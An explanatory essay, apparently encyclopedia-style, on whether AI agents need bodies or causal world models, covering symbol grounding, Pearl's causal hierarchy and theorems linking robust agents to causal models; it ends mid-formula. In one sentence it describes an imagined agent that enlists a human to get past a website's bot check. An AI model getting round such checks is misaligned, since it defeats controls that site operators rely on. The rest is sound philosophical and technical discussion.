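# Do AI agents need bodies and causal world models to understand what persists, changes and matters over time?

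## The question and the terms it uses

Embodied cognition is a family of theories in philosophy and cognitive science which hold that thinking depends on the thinker's body, including its senses and movements. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), a world model is an internal model that a system uses to predict how its surroundings will change. Both ideas figure in a dispute over whether AI systems that learn from text, images or video can keep track of what stays the same in the world, what changes and what is important. Some researchers hold that such systems cannot, because they lack a causal connection to the world. Others hold that a system needs no body for this, or that even without a body it can learn the right internal model or engineers can build one into it.

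In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers traces the dispute back to Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume, who tied thought to the senses, and to Plato and Descartes, who held that the intellect can work without them.

### A mug of tea in a box

A carer stirs a patient's medicine into a mug of tea, puts the mug in a box, closes the lid and carries the box to another room. Anyone who watched her now knows several things they can't see. The mug still exists, and the medicine is still in it. The mug is in a different room because it moved with the box. The tea is getting colder without anyone doing anything to it. A scuff on the box wouldn't matter to anyone, but tipping out the tea would, because the patient needs the medicine.

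An agent tracks what persists if it treats a mug as the same object, in a definite place, while the mug is out of sight. Psychologists call this object permanence. The agent tracks what changes if it keeps the mug's location and temperature up to date, whether someone causes the change or it happens by itself. It tracks what matters if it ranks the possible outcomes, with a spill as worse than a scuff, and acts on that ranking.

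An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. A removal man who has never heard of the medicine may know exactly where the mug is and have no reason to carry it level. A program might correctly report that people would regret a spill even though nothing in its own operation depends on the tea. It is harder to say whether the spill would then matter *to the program* than whether its report is right. All of these abilities also depend on information retained from earlier. Once the lid is shut, only the box is visible, and the agent has to rely on memory and knowledge of how boxes and mugs behave for everything else.

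### Bodies, grounding and agents

Embodiment means having a physical body through which a system senses and acts, such as a robot arm with a camera. Virtual embodiment means having a simulated body in a simulated world, such as a video game character that a program controls. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they are about, such as the word "tea" to tea. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990. A body is an obvious way to provide this connection, but perhaps not the only one. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define grounding as a consistent, causal assignment of symbols to things outside the symbols, and argue that a digital environment with stable rules can provide it.

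An agent is a system that observes, acts, and observes the results of its actions in pursuit of a goal. This requires a loop in which the system's output affects its next input, but the definition does not mention a body.

Much of the argument concerns large language models. These are networks that learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that actually comes next more likely. Developers usually train the model further, for example on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The finished model produces an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. A multimodal model also takes in images or sound, converted into numbers that the network can process along with the text.

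A software agent puts a model of this kind in a loop with tools. The model outputs a command, a program runs it, and the result comes back as new input. Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that runs on a server, keeps its memory in files, writes tools for itself and asks a cooperative human to do what it cannot, such as getting past a website's check for bots.

In passive training, a system learns from data that others selected, without acting on what produced the data. In active training, it learns from data that its own actions produce. Both kinds of training are possible with or without a body. For example, a robot's network can learn passively from recordings of other robots, and a software agent can learn actively by trying commands and receiving a score.

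### The small-scale model

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. The model lets it try out alternatives, pick the best and prepare for situations before they arise. In Craik's account, the organism translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into events. An engineer does the same when designing a bridge on paper instead of building each candidate and sending a train over it.

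Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. The model has to work in the same way as the process in the aspects under consideration, but it need not look like it. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations so that their sum follows the height of the water.

The tide predictor also shows why Craik's words about the organism's "own possible actions" are important. The machine gives the water level for any hour, but it cannot give the level after someone dredges the harbour, because none of its pulleys represents dredging. A causal world model has to predict both how the world changes by itself and how it changes in response to actions, including actions not yet tried. For the mug, it has to predict that the tea cools in the closed box, and that the tea would run out if someone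 turned the box over, even if the system has never encountered an upturned box.

AI researchers often use "world model" more loosely. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey not yet peer-reviewed, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the phrase can mean a learned rule of state changes in reinforcement learning (training by reward), a generator of coherent video in computer vision, or a text-based simulation of websites or social situations in work on language models. One group may therefore judge a world model by how good its pictures look and another by whether it improves decisions, and the two kinds of progress are not comparable. Their own core definition is close to Craik's. A world model predicts the next state from a given state and an action, while an agent selects the action. They also propose a useful test, intervention sensitivity, which checks whether changing the action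 changes the predicted future stably and in a sensible direction. Even a video generator with sharp pictures would fail if it showed the tea arriving safely whether or not someone upended the box.

Embodiment and causal world models are therefore separate requirements. Chu and colleagues give the example of a weather emulator, which can be a world model without a planner. It also has no body. A thermostatic hotplate under the mug is the reverse case. It senses and acts on the physical world but contains nothing from which anyone could work out where the mug will be in ten minutes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that perception and action are enough for intelligence, without an internal representation. Because the two requirements are separate, a proof that agents need causal world models would not show that they need bodies. Even if an experiment found that a body helped an agent,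 the body might not have helped by supplying a causal model.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

A causal model differs from a merely predictive one in the kinds of questions it can answer. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, covers what seeing one thing implies about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. The second, intervention, covers what will happen if we act, such as whether taking aspirin will stop a headache. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have stopped without the aspirin.

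To intervene on something is to set its value by acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) adds that the action must override the thing's usual causes and leave every other causal process alone. A small example shows how much difference this makes. Its probabilities come from the encyclopedia's example of a woman whose potassium deficiency makes her likely both to eat a banana and to suffer a migraine.

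Suppose the carer is in a hurry on 200 of 1,000 days. On a hurried day she leaves the kitchen light on with probability 0.9 and spills the tea with probability 0.9. On an unhurried day each probability is 0.1. The light has no effect on the tea.

Someone who only watches will see 260 days when the light is left on, 180 of them hurried and 80 unhurried. The tea spills on 162 of those hurried days and 8 of the unhurried ones, so the chance of a spill when the light is on is 170 in 260, or about 0.65. When the light is off, the chance is 90 in 740, or about 0.12. It looks as though switching off the light would protect the tea.

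Now let a colleague set the switch each day by tossing a coin. The light no longer carries any information about the carer's hurry, and the chance of a spill is 0.26 whether it is on or off, because she still spills the tea on 260 days in 1,000. Pearl marks the difference with a "do":

P(spill | light on) ≈ 0.65, but P(spill | do(light on)) = 0.26.

A system that learned to predict spills from the light would be quite accurate as long as nobody touched the switch, but it would go wrong when someone used its prediction to decide what to do.

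Questions at the third level are harder still. Yesterday the carer hurried and the tea spilled. Would it have spilled if she had taken her time? Nobody can rerun yesterday, and the probabilities alone do not settle the answer. On the 200 days she hurried, she spilled the tea 180 times. Had she taken her time on all of them, she would have spilled it about 20 times (assuming that nothing else links hurry to spills). If those 20 days are all among the 180, taking her time would have prevented 160 of the 180 spills, or 0.89 of them. If they are instead the 20 days on which she hurried without spilling, taking her time would have prevented all 180. So the probability that it would have prevented yesterday's spill is between 0.89 and 1, and narrowing that range requires knowing more about how hurry leads to spills. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can usually only put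 bounds on a counterfactual without a complete set of equations for the mechanism.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim et al. (2021) prove a theorem that explains examples like these. It shows that data at one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels. Pearl says that passive observation alone, however much of it there is, cannot tell us the effects of acting.

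Observation can be enough when it is combined with a correct causal assumption. Suppose the observer has also recorded which days were hurried, and correctly assumes that hurry is the only thing that affects both the light and the tea. She can then average over the two kinds of day, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, and get 0.26 without touching the switch. The theorem therefore allows systems that don't act to have causal models. It requires the causal part to come from something besides passive observation, which could be the system's own interventions, someone else's, or a correct assumption that was there from the start.

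### Three senses of "required"

In its strongest sense, "required" means that no possible agent could do without something. A single possible exception would refute such a claim, even if nobody could build it. Chalmers points out that Aristotle and Aquinas held that *human* thought depends on the senses but did not claim this of all thinkers, since they believed that angels think without sensing. Only the claim about all thinkers applies to AI. He also distinguishes two ways in which thought might depend on sensing. Seeing red might be part of a thought about red, or it might only be how people become able to have that thought, in which case there could be another way to gain the ability.

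"Required" can also mean necessary for learning an ability from the available data. A learner with only records of lights and spills cannot recover the figure of 0.26, but it could if it controlled the switch. A program whose designers built in the right causal diagram would not need to discover that diagram. What is required in this sense depends on both the learner and its data, so a requirement can disappear when either changes.

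Often, though, people who say an agent needs a body or a causal world model mean only that having one helps it learn faster, use fewer resources or make fewer serious mistakes. Craik defended mental models in this weaker sense, arguing that their advantage over full-scale trials is that they are cheaper, faster and more convenient. Ma and Narayanan allow a similar role for bodies. They call the lack of richness in digital environments a practical constraint, not a theoretical one, and concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, though they deny that it has to.

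Combining the two requirements with the three senses gives six claims, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others. For example, someone might think that an agent does not need a body in principle but benefits greatly from one in practice, and that it needs a causal world model both in principle and in practice. Much of the apparent disagreement in this field may arise because one side denies the strong claim about bodies while the other defends a weaker one.

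### What each kind of evidence could establish

Philosophical argument bears mostly on the strongest sense. A coherent description of a bodiless thinker that keeps track of the mug would count against the claim that every possible agent needs a body, but would leave open whether any existing system is such a thinker. Chalmers accepts that this kind of argument might need revision if we discovered a hidden essence of thinking that tied thought to the senses.

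A mathematical proof could go further and establish that any agent that meets certain conditions must contain a causal model. The proof would cover only agents that meet those conditions, so a theorem about agents that succeed at every task in a wide range may imply little about an agent that does tolerably well at a few.

Experiments that compare acting with watching test what a learner can get from its data. The informative design gives two learners the same sensory input but lets only one of them control it. If that learner did better, the benefit might come from moving a body or simply from choosing what to observe. Only a comparison with a bodiless learner that also chooses what to observe could show which.

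In tests of language and video models, success is stronger evidence than failure. If a model without a body reliably solves new problems about mugs in boxes, a body is not necessary for solving them. If it fails, the cause could be the training data, the size of the model or the wording of the question rather than the lack of a body. Success still needs checking, because a model trained on thousands of stories about moved objects might complete another one without tracking the objects. Good tests therefore vary the details until the familiar stories no longer help.

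With robots, researchers can test predictions against real spills. A robot that carries the tea safely shows that its body and model together are sufficient for the job. To find out whether the body was needed for understanding, and not only for carrying, researchers would have to compare the robot with a system that learned without a body.

Software agents can act and see the results without a body, so they offer the best way to test the two requirements separately. Their successes would show that work on files and websites does not require a body, but would leave open whether the same holds for cooling tea. These performance tests alone, whether with robots or software, cannot settle whether the spill matters to the system, because a system that merely follows an instruction to protect the tea may behave the same way.

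## The argument that language-trained systems are not anchored in the world

If one philosophical argument is sound, we can predict the results of many such tests. According to this argument, a system trained on language learns how words go with other words but never connects them to the things they refer to. In Harnad's well-known version from 1990, someone who knows no Chinese has to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters. She might eventually memorize the whole dictionary and still not know which character stands for tea.

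Harnad was objecting to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis, which *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises as the claim that manipulating symbols by rules is enough for general intelligence. He argued that a program that only did this would have meaning only for the people who read its output. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his description of such meaning as "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system could have meanings of its own.

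Harnad proposed a solution to the problem, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes. A system would need two kinds of sensory representation beneath its symbols. Iconic representations preserve the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and categorical ones keep only the features that identify a category, such as those that let us recognise a mug from any side. These would give meaning to a basic set of words, which the system could combine to build the rest. For example, someone who can recognise tin and mugs can understand "tin mug" without having seen one.

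The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Then it cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail once a castaway asked about things it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, doubt this, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version, the castaways might never notice the switch, but the octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing.

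In the same year, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued, in Ma and Narayanan's summary, that understanding language takes several senses and a body, though the body may be virtual.

### The premises

None of these works contains the whole argument. Their claims, combined and applied to the question of the mug in the box, amount roughly to the following.

1. A learner that has only text can extract from it only how words relate to other words.
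2. Relations among words do not settle which things the words are about.
3. Only a system's own interaction with things can settle what its words are about.
4. Interacting with things takes a body, real or simulated.
5. A system whose words and internal states are not about anything cannot keep track of what persists, changes and matters.

*Conclusion:* a system that has learned only from text and has no body cannot keep track of these things.

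Premise 2 is the hardest to reject. Suppose a learner knows that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart lies slightly to the left. If it had swapped the two directions throughout, all these sentences would still come out true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, so something besides coherence has to pick out the one that fits our world.

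Language models face much the same difficulty as the programs Harnad had in mind, even though they do not manipulate symbols by fixed rules as those programs did. They turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. The vectors for "tea" and "coffee" may be close together because people use the two words in similar sentences, but that closeness alone does not connect either vector to a drink. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore call the modern form of the difficulty the vector grounding problem.

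Whether premise 5 holds depends on which version of the octopus we consider. Bender and Koller's octopus makes a mistake that exposes its ignorance. If an octopus could always give good enough answers, including about where a moved coconut is now, then a lack of meaning would not imply a failure to keep track of things. The argument would still bear on meaning, but we could no longer use it to predict how a system will perform.

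### Adding pictures and sound

Giving the system more than text might not solve the problem. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers messages in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding them. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reports Searle's view that adding cameras and microphones would not make the system understand Chinese. The man would receive the camera's signal as another string of symbols.

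Vision-language models lend the worry some support. Developers can train them on pairs of images and captions to judge whether an image and a text belong together. The model learns similar vectors for a photograph of a mug and the words "a mug". It has learned that two signals tend to occur together, which is a richer version of what it learned from text, but it has not done anything to a mug during this training.

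Coelho Mollo and Millière give an extreme example, an imaginary brain implant called the sensorigraph that records everything a person senses and every movement they make from birth onwards. Engineers train a network on recordings from millions of people to predict the next few seconds from what came before. For this network, the word "football" would be associated with the sight of a pitch, the sound of a ball and the motor commands for a kick. But the network has never kicked anything itself. It predicts clips from other people's lives much as a language model predicts tokens from other people's sentences.

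The example separates two kinds of grounding. The network has what Coelho Mollo and Millière call sensorimotor grounding, a tie between words and sensory or motor representations. That doesn't guarantee referential grounding, a tie between representations and things, which is the kind at issue in this dispute. Harnad's solution has the same gap, since it connects words to sensory representations without explaining how those representations come to be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they treat that as a difference of degree.

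Recorded movements are not the network's own interventions either. If the carers in the recordings leave the light on mostly when they are in a hurry, the network will learn the same misleading link between lights and spills as a person who only watches them. It would have a better chance than a text-only model of detecting that the link is misleading, because the recordings also show the carers hurrying.

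In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science, objects to how engineers combine the senses. They often train a separate network for each kind of data and map the results into a shared vector space. But the shared vector holds only part of a concept. The rest depends on the decoders that turn vectors into words, pictures or movements, and because each decoder has its own training objective, what counts as a mug may differ between decoders. Spiegel would prefer a single perceptual system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, moving about and handling objects, so that specialised processing could emerge from interaction instead of being built in from the start.

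He also suspects that language models turn questions of meaning into questions of grammar. We reject "the fridge is in the apple" because we know how big fridges and apples are. A learner that has never seen either could instead put the two nouns into special grammatical classes, with a rule that lets apples be in fridges but not the reverse. Given enough text, it could learn a rule like this for every combination without any notion of size.

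Spiegel calls this a conjecture, and measurements inside language models are more direct evidence about it than his example is. He objects to joining senses mainly because the parts are trained separately, so a network that learned all its senses and movements together might avoid the objection without needing a body. His essay best supports the forecast that joining senses will not soon produce a system that can reason about movement and plan it, which is a weaker claim than premise 3.

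### Which comes first, action or language

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) use evidence from neuroscience to argue that animals first acquire models of the world by acting in it, and that in humans language then attaches to those models. A child, for example, drops and breaks things before learning the word "fragile". Current AI mostly reverses this order. Many of the networks that control robots start from a language model, and developers attach vision and movement to what it learned from text. Interaction comes late in training, if at all, and is usually much shorter than the earlier training.

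They describe five kinds of neural circuit, including the brain's navigation system. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus typically fire when the rat is in one particular spot. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that together form a hexagonal pattern. The rat's own movements update its brain's estimate of where it is. The same circuits appear to represent more than places. In one experiment, rats held down a lever to make a tone change in pitch and let go of the lever at a target pitch. Some of these cells responded at particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were, then drew inferences about them. Brain scans showed a signal compatible with a grid-like code, as though the people were moving across a map with competence on one axis and popularity on the other.

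Another of their examples is corollary discharge. When an animal moves, its brain sends the sensory areas a copy of the motor command or a prediction of the movement's sensory effects, so that they can discount those effects. When the carer turns her head, the image of the kitchen sweeps across her retina, but she does not see the kitchen as moving. The circuit separates changes she caused from changes that happened anyway. Anyone learning from their own interventions has to make this distinction.

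The two circuits show that at least one kind of system that tracks the world very well has prediction and action joined from the start, but they do not show that every such system, including a machine, must work this way. Pezzulo and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which features of the biological route are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They also allow that active and passive learning might arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space.

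Some details of the neural evidence also weaken the case for bodies. Grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has any experience of navigating, and movement then calibrates it. So an individual rat does not get its whole map from acting. Evolution supplied part of it, though by selecting among animals that moved, and an engineer might supply a similar part by design. Corollary discharge lets the brain compare what happened with a record of what the animal did. A software agent can get such a record without a limb by keeping an exact log of its commands. The neural evidence is therefore a better argument for letting AI systems act early in their training than for giving them bodies.

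### Text as a record of what people did

The reply to premise 1, that text yields only relations among words, is that people act on the world and write about what happened. A sentence such as "I turned the box over and the tea ran everywhere" reports an intervention, and so does the write-up of a drug trial. Pearl's hierarchy doesn't rule out learning about causes from such reports, because they include the results of other people's actions.

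Coelho Mollo and Millière make the related point that patterns in language can roughly mirror patterns in the world. For example, people probably mention red and orange together more often than red and green, because red is more like orange. A learner that picks up this pattern of words also learns something about how the colours relate. Similarly, people born blind know a good deal about colour from what others say.

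The strong form of premise 1 is therefore false. A weaker version still holds, because text contains only what people wrote down. Spiegel sees no reason to think that a complete picture of the physical world can be inferred from descriptions, and contrasts washing dishes with the board game Othello, which two people could play with pen and paper. Most of us know by feel how far to tilt a full mug before it spills, but have never put it into words. The reply to premise 1 also doesn't address premise 2, because a learner could extract a lot about the world's structure from text and still have left and right swapped.

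### Words that come with a history

We can refer to Aristotle by name even though nobody alive has met him. On a widely held view in the philosophy of language, this is possible because people who knew him used the name and others passed it on, forming a chain of uses that leads from us back to him. A speaker today may know almost nothing about Aristotle, or be wrong about most of the facts, and still refer to him.

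If that is right, premise 3 is too strict even for people, because it requires the system's *own* interaction. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen apply the view to AI in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that the strings in a model's training data have a history that connects them to things, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer as well. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts, since it got the word from castaways who used it that way. This also answers the puzzle about left and right in premise 2, since history settles which direction each word stands for even if nothing in the learner does.

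An opponent can object that repeating a name is not enough to continue the chain of uses. On the usual account, a new speaker must also intend to use the name as earlier speakers did, which someone who names a dog Aristotle does not. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* makes a similar objection. It argues that one expression can stand for different things on different occasions, so a speaker's intentions must determine which is meant, and that language models have no such intentions. Whether one accepts this objection depends on whether one thinks a model's internal states can play the part of an intention, or that intentions require consciousness or a life outside the conversation.

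Even if the reply succeeds, it shows less than it seems to, because referring to something takes very little knowledge of it. A person who has overheard the word "quark" once can ask what quarks are, and so refer to them, without being able to predict anything about them. Similarly, a model whose word "mug" refers to mugs might still lose track of a mug in a box when somebody moves the box.

### States that training selects

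Coelho Mollo and Millière also reject premise 3, but their reply concerns a model's internal states more than its words. They begin with theories of how a brain state comes to be about something. On these theories, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. This isn't enough, because a state with meaning can also misrepresent things, which smoke can't do. The state must therefore also have the function of carrying that information, a function it acquires through selection or learning. For example, cells in the primary visual cortex fire when an edge is in view. Evolution kept them because they did this, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is in view.

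Neither condition mentions a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet both conditions, especially models trained further on people's judgements of their answers. Suppose a model answers once that the tea in the closed box will be cooler in an hour, and once that it will be hotter. People who know about tea prefer the first answer, and training strengthens whatever internal states produced it. If those states carried information about how tea cools, and training kept them for that reason, they have acquired the function of carrying it. This information reaches the model indirectly, through people and then their text and ratings, but information about an edge in the world also reaches a cell in the cortex indirectly.

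The main question is what training selects for. Raters reward answers that they believe or that merely sound right, so the function a state acquires might be to track what raters approve of, and to track tea only through that approval. When raters know their subject, they mostly approve of what is true, which makes it hard to say whether the state is about tea or about their approval. The case that a state is about the world would be stronger if the reward depended on a check that nobody's opinion could affect, such as whether code runs.

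Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises a broader objection. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside four notions of grounding other than the referential one because each relates representations to further representations. These are sensorimotor grounding and the ties between one word and another, between speakers who settle on a shared meaning, and between words and a store of facts. Cojocariu replies that a theory of referential grounding is itself only a description in language, so it adds a fifth notion of the same kind instead of reaching the world. This seems to confuse a description with what it describes. A system could have the connection to the world that the theory describes even though the theory is written in words, just as stomachs can fit a written description of digestion.

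Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that the internal states of language models can be about the world, not that the models understand, know or believe anything. They add that having a body or extra senses is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they note that language models have since come to handle more kinds of data and are more often part of systems that use tools.

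### Interaction without a body

Ma and Narayanan's argument bears on tool use. They accept much of premise 3, since they think an intelligent agent needs grounding and has to interact with something. But they reject premise 4, that interaction requires a body.

They define intelligence as having four properties and argue that an agent could have each of them without a body. The first is motivation, which requires the agent to rank some states above others. A system that only predicts has no such ranking, but an outside source can supply one. The second is prediction, which they think needs no grounding because language models already predict text so well. The third is understanding causes, which requires an agent to find out which of its actions change its surroundings, and those surroundings can be digital. The fourth is learning from experience, for which they cite programs that mastered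 chess and Go by trial and error.

They give their imagined server agent the task of making money. It sells code fixes and data processing, compares the average return from each and puts more effort into whatever pays best. A human helper makes the bank transfers. Offering a service and seeing how much it earns is a full intervention, even though the agent makes no physical movement. This works as a reply to premise 4 as long as the subject is code, prices and websites.

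It works less well for the mug of tea because of how Ma and Narayanan define embodiment and intelligence. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, which would make a character in a simulated world bodiless, but their introduction counts virtual embodiment as a form of embodiment. Bisk and colleagues already accept simulated bodies, so part of the disagreement with them depends on which usage one follows. The definition of intelligence matters more, because none of its four properties includes knowing how physical objects behave. Ma and Narayanan can therefore answer that physical intuition may need a body, but that intelligence does not need physical intuition. In an appendix they argue that a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound with enough data and computing power, but they concede that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way" to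 acquire it.

Keeping track of a mug, the tea in it and the medicine in the tea depends on physical intuition. So their argument doesn't rule out a practical version of premise 4, in which a body isn't strictly necessary for understanding physical things but may be the only feasible way to gain that understanding.

The claim that an agent must interact with the world to understand causes may be too strong. An agent can often rely on correct causal assumptions or reliable reports of other people's experiments instead, so it would need to interact mainly to learn things that no one had built into it or written down.

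### Whether a correct model is enough

If one of these replies succeeds, a system without a body could have a correct model of the world. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that such a system might still not understand what it models. One of their examples, taken from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so signals can travel along the rows, split, join and go round in loops. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes end to end in an input row and tips the first. A row called the divisor stretch falls if the network finds a divisor, and another called the prime stretch falls if it finds none.

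With a world model that tracks every domino, we can explain why a given domino in the divisor stretch never fell by pointing out that the one next to it never fell. We can explain that domino in the same way, and so on back through the network. Every step is correct, but the explanation leaves out the reason for the whole pattern, which is that 641 is prime.

A defender of the theory could add "641 is prime" to the states that the model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and think it deprives the theory of content. If a world model can contain any abstraction, then whenever a system with a world model fails to understand something, a defender can say that the model lacked the right state. No evidence could then count against the claim that understanding consists in having a world model.

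That is a fair complaint about states that someone adds afterwards to rescue the theory. It is less convincing against a system that has the concept and uses it, because we could observe the difference. Such a system could predict that the prime stretch will fall for 643 and the divisor stretch for 645 without following the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi claim only that having a model that tracks states and their changes is not the same as understanding. They do not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

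The mug example has a similar gap. The carer keeps the box level because a patient needs the medicine. A model might track her, the box and the tea at every moment and correctly predict that she will keep the box level, yet contain nothing about the patient.

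## What has been proved about agents and world models

An agent may need a world model even if having one is not enough for understanding. Brooks thought an agent could do without one. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model, as Richens, Abel and colleagues put it in *General agents contain world models* (2025). On this view, a robot carrying a mug of tea does not need to predict how the tea will move, because it can watch the surface and slow down whenever the tea nears the rim.

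Training agents without explicit world models appeals to engineers because accurate models of real systems are hard to learn, and an agent that plans with a bad model will make bad plans. Richens and colleagues accept that this approach has produced agents that can handle a wide range of tasks.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often cite as showing that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps a system as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. A hotplate stuck on its lowest setting under a cup of tea does this, so by this standard it would count as a model of the tea. More recent theorems use a stricter standard for what counts as a model.

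### Adapting when causes change

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes some facts, makes a single decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The decision must not affect anything else that determines the payoff. Classifying images is one such task.

In this example, a program decides each day, before anyone opens the box, whether to order a second mug of tea for the patient. It scores 1 if it orders when the tea has spilled or holds off when it hasn't, and 0 otherwise. It can see whether the kitchen light is on. With the figures used earlier, the chance of a spill is about 0.65 when the light is on and 0.12 when it is off, so the program does best to order when the light is on and hold off when it is off. This rule is right on 820 days in 1,000.

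If someone tapes the switch in the "on" position and the program keeps its rule, it will order tea every day and be right on only 260 days in 1,000. Never ordering tea would be right on the other 740.

Richens and Everitt call a change like this a distributional shift and model it as an intervention on one or more of the variables. They restrict themselves to *local* interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as fixing the value or swapping "yes" and "no", and to mixtures of these, in which the intervention is chosen at random with set probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Its task would be harder if it also had to detect the shift, and it would still need any knowledge that it needs here.

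An agent's regret is the highest expected payoff available minus its own expected payoff. With the switch taped, the program that keeps its rule has a regret of 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. An agent satisfies a regret bound δ if its regret is at most δ under every shift in the set.

Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all tasks of this kind, an observer can work out the causal model from an agent's choices if the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. The observer needs to know the payoff rule, but doesn't need to look inside the agent. The observer can recover the causal diagram and the probabilities for all variables that affect the payoff, including those the agent can't see.

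Suppose the observer wants to know how likely a spill is when the carer hurries. The observer has someone make her hurry every day, and the program orders tea every day. That shows only that the chance of a spill, *p*, is more than a half. To find *p* exactly, the observer needs a second intervention that changes the best choice, such as fitting a lid so that the tea can't spill. The observer then mixes the two, so that with probability *q* the carer hurries without a lid, and otherwise the mug has a lid.

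Under this mixture, ordering is right with probability *qp* and holding off is right with probability 1 − *qp*. The two are equally good when *qp* = 1/2, which means *q* ≈ 0.56 if *p* is 0.9. So the observer can find *p* by raising *q* from zero until the program starts to order, then calculating *p* = 1/(2*q*), which is 0.9 in this case.

A similar procedure gives a 0.1 chance of a spill on days when someone makes the carer take her time. Forcing her to hurry therefore changes the chance of a spill, so hurry causes spills. If the observer has someone tape the light switch on and then off, the chance is 0.26 both times, so the light does not cause spills. With more variables, the observer leaves one free, fixes the rest, and checks whether changing any single fixed variable affects the free one. The proof starts with the variables that affect the payoff directly and works back through their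 causes.

"Almost all" excludes some finely tuned cases. For example, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies without changing its average, so the best choice never depends on it. A task drawn at random has zero probability of being such a case.

If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the observer recovers an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested how the recovered model's accuracy depends on the regret, using simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret choices after any such shift.

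The theorem's conclusion may be partly built into its assumptions, since an agent that responds correctly to every intervention already seems to have causal knowledge. But the program only outputs "order" or "don't order", and it is not obvious that choices between two options should be enough to identify the causal relations among variables the program has never seen. The choices of a perfectly adaptable agent are almost always enough to identify the effects of all interventions on a system, although Bareinboim et al. showed that observing the system almost never is.

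A bigger problem is that the theorem only covers agents that cope with every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, which no person or machine does. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle a narrower range of interventions to have partial causal models, but do not prove how complete these would be. The theorem also doesn't apply to a robot that carries the tea, because the robot's movements affect whether the tea spills. They think they could extend it to such cases.

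### Pursuing many goals in one world

Richens and colleagues study agents whose actions change the world, keeping the world's rules fixed and varying the agents' goals. The world has a finite number of states, and each action in each state leads to each possible next state with some probability *P*. They define a world model as the full set of these transition probabilities, so an agent has one if we can get a close estimate P̂ of each probability from its behaviour.

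A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be strung together into a sequence, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. (This δ is a proportion, unlike the regret bound in Richens and Everitt's theorem, which is a difference in payoff.)

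If an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1, its choices determine every transition probability to within

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

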